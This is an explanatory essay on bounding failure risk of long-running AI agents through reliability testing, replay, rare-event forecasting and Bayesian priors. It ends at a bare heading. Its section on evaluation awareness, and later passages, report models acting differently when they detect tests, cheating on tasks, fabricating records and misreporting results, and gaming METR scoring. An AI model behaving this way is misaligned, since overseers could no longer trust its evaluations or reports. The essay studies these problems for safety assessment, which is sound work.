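For systems with the strictest reliability targets, the required test times are impractically long. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that just meets the aviation target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures.

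| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these waits are too short to reliably tell such a system from one ten times worse. A test with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and a 1% chance of accepting the bad one would have to run until the third failure, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli added that fault-tolerant systems cost too much for testers to run more than about ten at once.

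Developers normally repair the faults they find. Reliability growth models estimate the resulting improvement by fitting a trend to the failure rates of successive versions and extrapolating it to the latest one. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an experiment in which researchers measured a program's failure probability after each repair. The probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cut it to about a quarter of its previous value, and 23 repairs would bring it down to the level required for flight control. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The five other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years, and all these figures assume that the trend continues far beyond the data.

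The returns from debugging diminish at ordinary levels of reliability too. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, a growth model estimated the mean time to the next failure at 289 seconds. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. Nearly twelve times as much testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. Those that remain take longer to find, and removing each one helps less. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, reproduces data on nine IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in some 5,000 years of running.

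Engineers also hoped to build an extremely reliable system from moderately reliable parts. Three teams would write separate versions of a program, and a voting mechanism would output the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, a system that executes once a second has about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, the chance could be as high as about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To measure how often a particular set of versions fails together, testers must observe them for about as long as they would have needed to test the whole system.

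Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can process them quickly in a test. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing to show that it meets their target. With one input an hour, the time drops to 32 years, and with one a month, to 16 days. They doubted that many real systems would benefit, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone must also check the answers.

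Some AI agents might fit the exception. Suppose each assignment is to watch a server for 1,000 hours, with about one alert a day that takes the agent five minutes to handle. Testers could present the 42 alerts back to back in three and a half hours. 100 copies of the agent could then complete the 30,000 failure-free assignments needed for a limit of 0.01% in about six weeks instead of 34 years. This works only if the risk comes from the alerts and not from the time between them, which is why a compressed test of the Patriot battery would have missed its clock error.

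### Where testing is enough

Few systems need a one-in-a-billion guarantee. According to Littlewood and Strigini, under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry no one could assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood notes that engineers ran a test on this scale on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

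In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers give up too readily on estimating software reliability. In his example, a system fails if a single mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup fail together. The single part fails with probability 0.00001 and the backup with probability 0.01. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will spend their effort on the single part. But if they can justify a failure probability of only 0.01 for the program, the joint failure has a probability of 0.0001, which makes it ten times as likely as failure of the single part. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to direct their effort correctly.

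He also shows that testers can produce such estimates for small programs. Claiming one failure per million demands, at 99% confidence, requires about 4.6 million successful tests, and his team's automated set-up ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. Some programs have so few possible inputs that testers can try them all. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core machine could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags, about 134 million combinations in all. In another case, testers might try only the inputs that should trigger an emergency stop. But for software that runs continuously, he accepts Butler and Finelli's point, since 4.6 million hours of testing "is stretching the bounds of plausibility".

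Cheaper computing has extended that limit. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a 2011 retrospective on their original paper, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that fast simulation had made very long tests feasible. The claims a test can support depend on the system and on how much testing is practical, and they rejected the common reading of the original that no test can support a claim beyond some fixed number.

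AI agents benefit from this more than flight computers do, because a developer can copy them freely. With 1,000 copies, less than two weeks without a harmful failure would support a 1% limit on the risk of such a failure per assignment, which is useful for work where a failure would be serious but not catastrophic. The arithmetic is sound, but its assumptions are much harder to satisfy. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper partly because suppliers kept presenting logs of failure-free hours, about 100 million in one scenario, as if the total were enough to show that a system was reliable.

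### Tests must resemble use

A limit on failure risk derived from testing applies to deployment only if deployment presents the same situations in the same proportions. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the conditions be "identical", not just "similar". For example, some industrial programs stop performing their safety function when a particular combination of inputs switches them into maintenance mode. Logs of ordinary operation usually contain no examples of that mode, so a product with no recorded failures will fail repeatedly for a customer whose plant occasionally sends that combination. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS in any way, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

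Engineers tested Sizewell B's protection software intensively before the plant received its licence, but not with a statistically representative set of demands. Littlewood reports that experts therefore had to judge the software's reliability from several kinds of evidence. They concluded that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the one in 10,000 originally required.

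Defenders of testing can reply that, according to Littlewood, accurate simulation of operation has long been possible in aviation and nuclear power. Ashmore suggests repeating the tests under several plausible mixtures of inputs. The tests also don't have to match real use exactly when the target is modest. If at most 1% of real assignments contain a situation that the tests left out, these situations add at most one percentage point to the risk per assignment, even if the agent fails every time. That makes little difference to an operator who accepts a 26% limit, but it could be 100 times the total risk allowed by a target of 0.01%.

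### AI models can tell when they are in a test

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and act differently, whereas a pump behaves the same way on a test bench as in a pumping station if the conditions are the same. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, though not as well as people. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found a signal in each that separates test prompts from deployment prompts.

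A developer cannot rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two Claude models after each interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of cases in which the model raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

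This awareness can distort results in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out, a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and the effect reversed when the stated purpose was wrong. For models like these, the test overstates the risk, so a limit calculated from it is conservative.

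Other evidence points the opposite way. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that this was a benchmark. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single task. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's audit of a related model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the auditors' tools linked test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

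The limit would be much weaker if an agent behaved better when it detected a test. Suppose an agent never causes harm when it detects a test, and it detects one in 80% of the 10,000 testing hours. Only the other 2,000 hours then provide evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 0.0015 failures per hour, or a 78% chance of failure per assignment.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between a model suspecting a test because of the task and suspecting one because the environment seems artificial. A model that grows suspicious whenever the stakes are high will also do so in real high-stakes work, so a test with the same mixture of tasks remains representative. Developers can look for the effect of artificial environments by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in live traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report*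 (2026) finds similar rates in live traffic and most of its safety tests, but warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models which scored better in the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use. Such a test can help a developer choose between two models, but setting a limit on harm requires the actual failure rate, which a ranking does not provide.

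### Somebody must notice every failure

The 3/T limit applies only if testers notice every harmful failure. If they notice only a fraction c, the limit after a test with no observed failures rises to 3/(cT). If they missed half, the agent's limit would double to 0.0006 failures per hour, or a 45% chance of failure per assignment.

AI agents can make their failures hard to see. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user. In runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code, but its explanations were so convincing that when peralice reviewed the runs, the grader seemed to be at fault. Even an honest and careful review can miss harm that appears only later, such as someone using a leaked password months after the run.

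Ashmore replies that testers can check for narrower kinds of failure. A program can verify that an emergency stop occurred, or that no file outside a permitted folder changed, even if nobody can write down every requirement. Such a check supports a limit only on the kind of failure it covers. Testers can also plant known failures and count how many the reviewers catch, though planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article suggests that as tests become cheaper, doubts about the test equipment and the checking limit confidence more than the number of test hours does.

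### Runs must be independent

A thousand runs provide a thousand pieces of evidence only if one run's outcome doesn't largely determine another's. Suppose the developer reached 10,000 hours by running each of 20 tasks 50 times for ten hours, and that whether the agent does harm depends only on the task. The other 49 runs of each task then add no information. A clean record on 1,000 different tasks would limit the share of tasks on which the agent does harm to 0.3%, but a clean record on 20 limits it only to 14%.

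Earlier runs can also affect later ones through what they leave behind. Ladkin and Littlewood require each run to begin from a defined initial state. They give Linux as an example of a system that does not fully meet this requirement when restarted, because it deliberately leaves part of the computer's memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. An AI agent that keeps notes between assignments is much further from meeting it.

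Dependence between tests undermines some limits more than others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because related tests may all succeed even when the software often fails elsewhere. They show how to account for doubts about independence in the limit, using conservative Bayesian methods. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports cases in which the assumption made almost no difference and others in which its effect was too large to ignore. A developer gains more from adding different tasks than from repeating the same ones.

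### The version must stay the same

When a test reveals a harmful failure and the developer repairs the fault, Littlewood advises against counting the hours of testing completed before the repair. Those hours provide no evidence about the repair, which may have introduced a worse fault than the one it removed. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and restart the count from zero.

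A small change in software can have a large effect, so even though nearly all of the program is unchanged, the developer would need other evidence that this change did not. Growth models usually assume that repairs succeed, or average out the occasional bad one. Littlewood considers that tolerable for moderate targets, but not where a single bad repair could cause an accident.

Developers who update their agents often must therefore repeat the testing for each version. With monthly updates, a developer would have to run 14 copies for the whole month to accumulate 10,000 hours on each version, and would finish just as the next version replaced it. A thousand copies could finish in ten hours. Parallel testing largely solves the problem of changing versions, but it makes each run short.

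### The rate must be constant

Short runs are sufficient only if the system is no more likely to fail in hour 900 than in hour 9. Butler and Finelli remark that if the failure probability changes during a mission, testers must estimate it at every age of interest, each time starting the system in a state it could have reached by then. They add that if failure times follow a Weibull distribution whose shape is already known, a simple transformation of the times restores a constant rate, and the usual calculation applies. Developers of AI agents can't use this shortcut, because the shape is still in dispute.

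## Extending test results to longer runs

If we don't know how the failure rate changes during a run, ten hours of testing without failures can't bound the risk at hour 900. Butler and Finelli call for tests in states typical of each age, and warn in the same footnote that a changing rate needs even more testing than a constant one, which already needed an impractical amount for their targets. An operator who can accept a 1% chance of failure per assignment needs less testing, but must still decide how to divide the testing hours into runs.

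### Many short runs or a few long ones

The developer in the hypothetical case has 10,000 failure-free hours and needs a limit for assignments of 1,000 hours. Suppose the hours came from a thousand runs of ten hours each. The chance of a clean record is exp(−1,000 × H(10)), which drops to 5% when H(10) is 0.003. With 95% confidence, then, the cumulative hazard over the first ten hours is at most 0.003. To go further, the developer must assume a shape. In the Weibull model a run 100 times as long has 100^k times the cumulative hazard, so

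H(1,000) ≤ 0.003 × 100^k

If k = 0.6, this comes to 0.048, or about a 5% chance of harmful failure per assignment. If k = 1, it comes to 0.3, or 26%. If k = 2, it comes to 30, and the test supports no useful limit.

If the same 10,000 hours came from ten runs of 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing no failures would be exp(−10 × H(1,000)), which drops to 5% when H(1,000) is 0.3. The upper limit on the chance of failure in a 1,000-hour assignment is then 26%, whatever the shape of the hazard curve, because every test run covered all the ages that an assignment will reach.

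| How the developer divided 10,000 clean hours | Limit per assignment if k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 runs of 10 hours | 5% | 26% | 95% | none |
| 100 runs of 100 hours | 11% | 26% | 61% | 95% |
| 10 runs of 1,000 hours | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Short runs give a tighter limit than long runs when the hazard rate falls with age, because most of the risk then comes near the start and each short run tests that period again. A developer with good evidence that k is below 1 should prefer short runs. That evidence is missing for AI agents, since the repeated-run data fit a constant or rising hazard at least as well as a falling one.

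If the shape k were known, testing more copies could make up for short runs. With k = 1.5, matching the 26% limit would take 10,000 ten-hour runs instead of 1,000. With k = 2, it would take 100,000 runs, or a million hours of testing. If the shape is unknown, no number of copies is enough, because a system that always fails in its eleventh hour would pass every ten-hour test. A test without failures can't be used to work out the shape either, because it contains no information about when failures tend to happen.

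Copies do help when each one runs for the full length. Bounding the failure risk of a 1,000-hour run at 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, which 300 copies could finish side by side in six weeks. The total of 300,000 hours is the same as under a constant failure rate, so the developer needs no extra computing. However, the test takes at least six weeks no matter how many copies run. A developer who updates an agent every month would replace each version before its full-length test ended, and so has a strong reason to look for a faster method.

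### Speeding up the ageing

Hardware engineers shorten life tests by making conditions harsher. Heat, for example, speeds up many of the chemical processes that damage electronic parts. Under the Arrhenius equation, the standard formula for this effect, 1,000 hours at 125°C can do as much damage as 78,000 hours at 55°C. That figure assumes an activation energy (a measure of how strongly the process responds to temperature) of 0.7 electronvolts. At 0.5 electronvolts, the equivalent would be only 22,000 hours. Heat can also cause failures that never happen in normal use, or prevent corrosion by driving off moisture.

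If the acceleration factor is right, a part that ages 100 times faster is in the same condition after ten hours as a normal part after 1,000. Ten-hour tests with no failures then add exposure and also put an upper bound on H(1,000) without any assumption about k.

Heat can't accelerate software tests as it can hardware tests, but testers can feed software inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli allow this as an exception for systems that spend most of their life waiting, but even then a large speedup may not be enough for strict targets. In one of their examples, a program receives one input a minute and may fail at most once in a billion hours. Even with tests 1,000 times faster than operation, it would take 42 years to find the last bug that must be found under their reliability growth model.

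Their calculation treats each input as a separate trial, but a test of ageing must also carry the system's state from one input to the next. If testers present the server-watching agent's 42 alerts in one unbroken session, its context at the last alert holds about as much as it would in week six. This test covers deterioration that depends on the number of alerts, but not problems that depend on the passage of time, such as a password that expires after 30 days or a colleague who changes the server's settings in week three. Testers can stage these events, but only the ones they think of. Skipping the waits between inputs also saves little time when testing an agent that spends its 1,000 hours writing code, because it does little waiting.

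### Starting the test in hour 900

Testers can also skip the early hours of a long run. Much of an AI agent's state is text and files, so testers can save it partway through a run and start hundreds of tests from the saved copy.

Testers can divide the 1,000 hours into 100 windows of ten hours. For each window, they draw ten states at random from runs that reached the start of that window without a harmful failure, and let the agent continue from each for ten hours. The hazards of the windows add up to H(1,000), so the chance that all 1,000 tests are clean is exp(−10 × H(1,000)), the same as for ten full-length runs. The limit is again 26%, from the same 10,000 hours and with no assumption about the hazard's shape, but the tests can run at the same time and finish in ten hours. A 1% limit would require 30,000 copies running for ten hours instead of 300 copies running for six weeks.

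Butler and Finelli warn that a changing failure rate requires more testing. This applies to someone who wants to know the rate at every age. Showing that the rate is at most 0.0003 per hour in each age window separately would take a million hours of testing. An operator who only needs the total risk for an assignment can pool the test results from all the windows.

The saved states must resemble those that real runs reach, so somebody has to complete long runs to obtain them. If all the states come from three long runs, the thousand tests cover only three histories. Suppose one run in ten ends up in a dangerous condition, perhaps because the agent has recorded the wrong database as safe to erase. Three runs would all miss this condition 73% of the time, and then none of the tests would start from it.

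Testers can also write by hand a state that the system would normally reach only late in a run. Setting the Patriot's clock to 100 hours and simulating a missile would have exposed its fault quickly, though only a tester who suspected the clock would have tried it. Sinha and colleagues ran this kind of test by giving language models edited records, and Serval did so by planting a miscount. Each test shows the effect of one chosen change in the state, but not how often real runs reach that state.

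By its nine-hundredth hour, an agent has also changed things outside its own memory by editing files, sending messages and opening accounts. If a developer restores the agent's context for a test but not these changes, the context will conflict with what the agent finds through its tools. The agent may then make mistakes it would not make in real use, or realise that it is in a test.

### Replaying real use

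OpenAI already tests new chat models from saved states, which are recent conversations with an older model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders measure the share of replies that contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and that share is the forecast for the new model. After release, the company can check the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

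OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several GPT-5 models. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times greater. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher.

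For GPT-5.4, replay did little better than simply assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average. It did better on large changes, and was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to catch these changes, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will have them. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release.

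To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in conversations from its own deployment. Large differences from the real rates remained, so most of the error came from the artificial environment rather than a change in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect environment.

Replay also eases the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% or more of conventional tests.

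Agents are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next action may depend on hundreds of earlier tool calls. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent, so Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the program code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 records of coding agents that OpenAI's employees had used. When a judge model was asked to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these aids. The misbehaviour rates of replayed and real GPT-5.4 runs also roughly agreed. This is better evidence that the imitation is realistic than the judge model's results, since a judge might overlook a difference that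 changes the agent's behaviour.

For very long runs, however, replay can miss ageing, because the new model writes only the latest turn of a history that the older model wrote. If the new model makes different mistakes or keeps worse notes, these never enter the history on which the developer tests it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but an effect that is negligible over a few turns of chat could still be large over six weeks of work. Replay also requires existing long runs, so an operator planning the first 1,000-hour assignments has no 900-hour histories to replay.

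Failures too rare for replay to measure could still affect many long assignments. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. An agent that performs 60 actions an hour performs 60,000 in a 1,000-hour assignment. If each action carried the same risk as a message, a harmful behaviour exactly at that threshold would have a cumulative hazard of 0.3 and occur at least once in about 26% of assignments.

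### Forecasting from near misses

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rarer failures from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a request a model refuses today may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. They call this chance the elicitation probability, p. When the harmful reply is a specific text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the reply to occur.

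They then convert each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and rank the test requests by it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that near the top of the ranking the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score should fall along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

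Suppose, for example, that the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 for the worst in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about 1.7%. A developer who saw only harmless replies to 1,000 requests would therefore forecast that a deployment of 100,000 requests will include one that produces harm about once in every 60 attempts.

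Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. Test and deployment requests came from the same source, and deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the test.

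Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%, and found the approximation reliable. But the 70% that represented deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, so this is weak support for extrapolating a hundredfold. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

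According to the paper's analysis, the forecast holds only if the fitted line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of request that turn out worst in deployment. One experiment deliberately broke the second condition. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts used specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the fitted line described only the ordinary prompts. A long-running agent could present the same problem if some dangerous situations arise only after weeks of work.

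Checking the first condition takes far more data than making the forecast. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that such methods use only the few observations near the extreme, however large the full sample. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured how heavy the tail of a model's toxicity scores was, with and without noise added to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, the noise seemed to raise the shape estimate by 0.28, a large effect, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. The smaller sample had passed a standard check of fit. After correcting for the fact that toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, Zhou found light tails in all four models tested, as the straight-line method requires. So the condition may well hold for some measures of harm, but the ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 requests are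 too few to confirm it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of 3.2. This training needs safeguards, because in a trial without them the forecast improved while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

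Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. Testers draw outputs from an altered model that fails often, and weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model fails in one run out of ten and the failed runs have an average weight of 0.00001, the original fails about once in a million runs. This is accelerated testing with an acceleration factor that the tester can calculate. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the estimate becomes erratic or collapses when the original model produces a kind of failure that the altered one almost never does.

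Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report such collapses for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event and returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could mistake for safety. Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones, much as nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each have a one-in-a-billion chance of all happening. They tested it only on very small models, and the event was the choice of a single word. Schwarzer and Niekum add that all methods that provoke failures have a practical drawback, because producing many severe failures may be dangerous even in a test.

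None of these methods extrapolates over operating age. Jones and colleagues forecast what happens when a model receives more requests of the same kind, which is equivalent to running more copies for the same length of time. Near misses could still help estimate the shape parameter, k. Suppose a developer measures the probability that an agent's next command will be destructive every hour, and finds that the average rises from one in ten million at hour 1 to one in a million at hour 10. That increase corresponds to k = 2, and the developer could detect it even if every run ended safely. The developer would still have to assume that the trend continues to hour 1,000, and the measurements would not cover failures that no single command causes.

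### The longest tests of AI agents

A developer would need results from long runs to check such a trend, and published ones are scarce. METR's task suite is the best-known test of AI agents on long tasks, but few of its tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR says on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

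In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, but the model repeatedly found ways to score well without completing the tasks. Estimates ran from about 11 hours to more than 270, and METR did not consider this range a meaningful measurement. Long tasks are scarce, and they are also hard to score. The longer and more open-ended a task is, the more ways an agent may find to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, and the harder it is for anyone to verify what happened.

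Even a reliable figure of 270 hours would not answer the operator's question, because a time horizon does not measure hours of operation or harm. Cursor's browser project ran for a week, but that is only about a sixth of an assignment, and a single project cannot establish a low failure rate. For now, evidence about hour 900 is most likely to come from the records of agents already deployed.

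## What prior evidence and a record of safe operation add

An agent has no deployment record when people first decide whether to deploy it. That decision rests partly on evidence other than failure-free hours, such as how carefully engineers built the system, what they proved about its parts and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this prior evidence with a test record, and later with a record of safe operation.

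### Stating only the beliefs one can justify

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then reweights each rate by how likely the test results would be at that rate. Littlewood and Strigini's forecast, which gave the agent in the hypothetical case a 9% chance of failing in its next assignment, used a prior that treated every rate as equally plausible. Few assessors could defend that prior, or any other complete one. The choice of prior matters a great deal when a test ends without failures, because that result does little to correct a bad prior.

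In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't have to specify a full prior distribution, only one or two beliefs that they can justify, such as being 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million per hour. Infinitely many priors fit such a belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the most pessimistic answer. Anyone who accepts the stated belief can then rely on the result without arguing about the rest of the prior.

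Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the simplest case. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. The worst prior puts that 99% exactly at one in 100,000 and the other 1% at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

x + y − xy

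where y is the claimed failure probability and x is the doubt about the claim. Here it comes to about 1%, nearly all of it from the doubt.

During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, according to Bishop and colleagues, people at one stage seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident in a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. By the formula, that step is valid only if the doubt about the one-in-10,000 limit is below 0.09%.

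Certain failure is an extreme assumption for a system that has passed any tests. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces it with the worst failure rate that the assessor finds credible. If engineers are 99% sure that an aircraft's accident probability is at most one in a billion per flight, and certain that it is no worse than one in 1,000, the upper bound on the probability of an accident on the next flight is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed figure. The engineers would lower this bound far more by reducing the chance that their argument contains a mistake than by claiming one in a trillion with the same 99% confidence, which would barely change it.

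Accident-free operation lowers the worst-case estimate of accident risk, because a system with a high accident rate would probably have had an accident by now. For example, if assessors start out 80% confident that a system has at most one accident per 100,000 missions, about 1,000 accident-free missions lower the worst-case probability of an accident on the next mission to one in 10,000.

### How much testing a prior belief saves

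*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. With the zero-failure bound, a company must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

Now suppose an assessor is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple separate system can bring it to a stop. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at this design goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate. A car that only just misses the target is the hardest bad car to expose by driving. Every mile without a death favours the safer possibility slightly, and the number of miles needed for 95% confidence is

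n = ln[19·(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence in the design goal, ε is the goal and p is the human rate. The 19 appears because 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| None stated (zero-failure bound) | 275 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |

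A strong prior belief that the car meets its design goal cuts the required driving by three-quarters. An assessor who gives the car only a 10% chance of meeting the goal needs more miles than the zero-failure bound requires, because the evidence must also outweigh the 90% chance that the car misses it. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor's stated belief doesn't specify how likely lower failure rates are.

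For the agent with 10,000 failure-free hours, a 90% belief that its failure rate is below one in a million per hour lowers the limit on its failure probability per 1,000-hour assignment from 26% to 7%. A 10% belief raises the limit from 26% to 40%. Both new limits assume a constant hazard rate.

Prior confidence in a system justifies less testing only to the extent that the confidence is well founded. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recalls that expert teams developed, at great expense, early Space Shuttle software that had a one-in-67 chance of failing to start properly on each flight, and a first version of the Ariane 5 control system that was certain to destroy the rocket.

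Failures increase the number of miles needed under this method too. After 43 deaths, a company would need about 5 billion miles to show a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers by the classical calculation, and 79 billion with the 90% prior.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Littlewood advises developers to restart the count of failure-free hours after every repair. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the old hours should count if an assessor has some confidence that the change did no harm. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million failure-free miles that it needs at 90% prior confidence, and the company then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further driving. At 99% certainty it must drive about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million.

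The last figure exceeds the 69 million miles that the new version would need if the assessor ignored the old one and had 90% prior confidence in the new one. The old record can even count against the update, because the assessor has to consider the possibility that the old version was almost perfect and the new one just misses the target. This possibility becomes more plausible the longer the old version runs without a death.

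Moving a system to a different environment raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle that moves to an area with fewer adverse scenarios, 9% instead of 14%, and completes 200 scenarios there without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises confidence only from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further ones add very little. A developer who updates an agent every month would therefore gain more from evidence that each update is harmless than from a longer record of the old versions.

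### A limit that does not grow with running time

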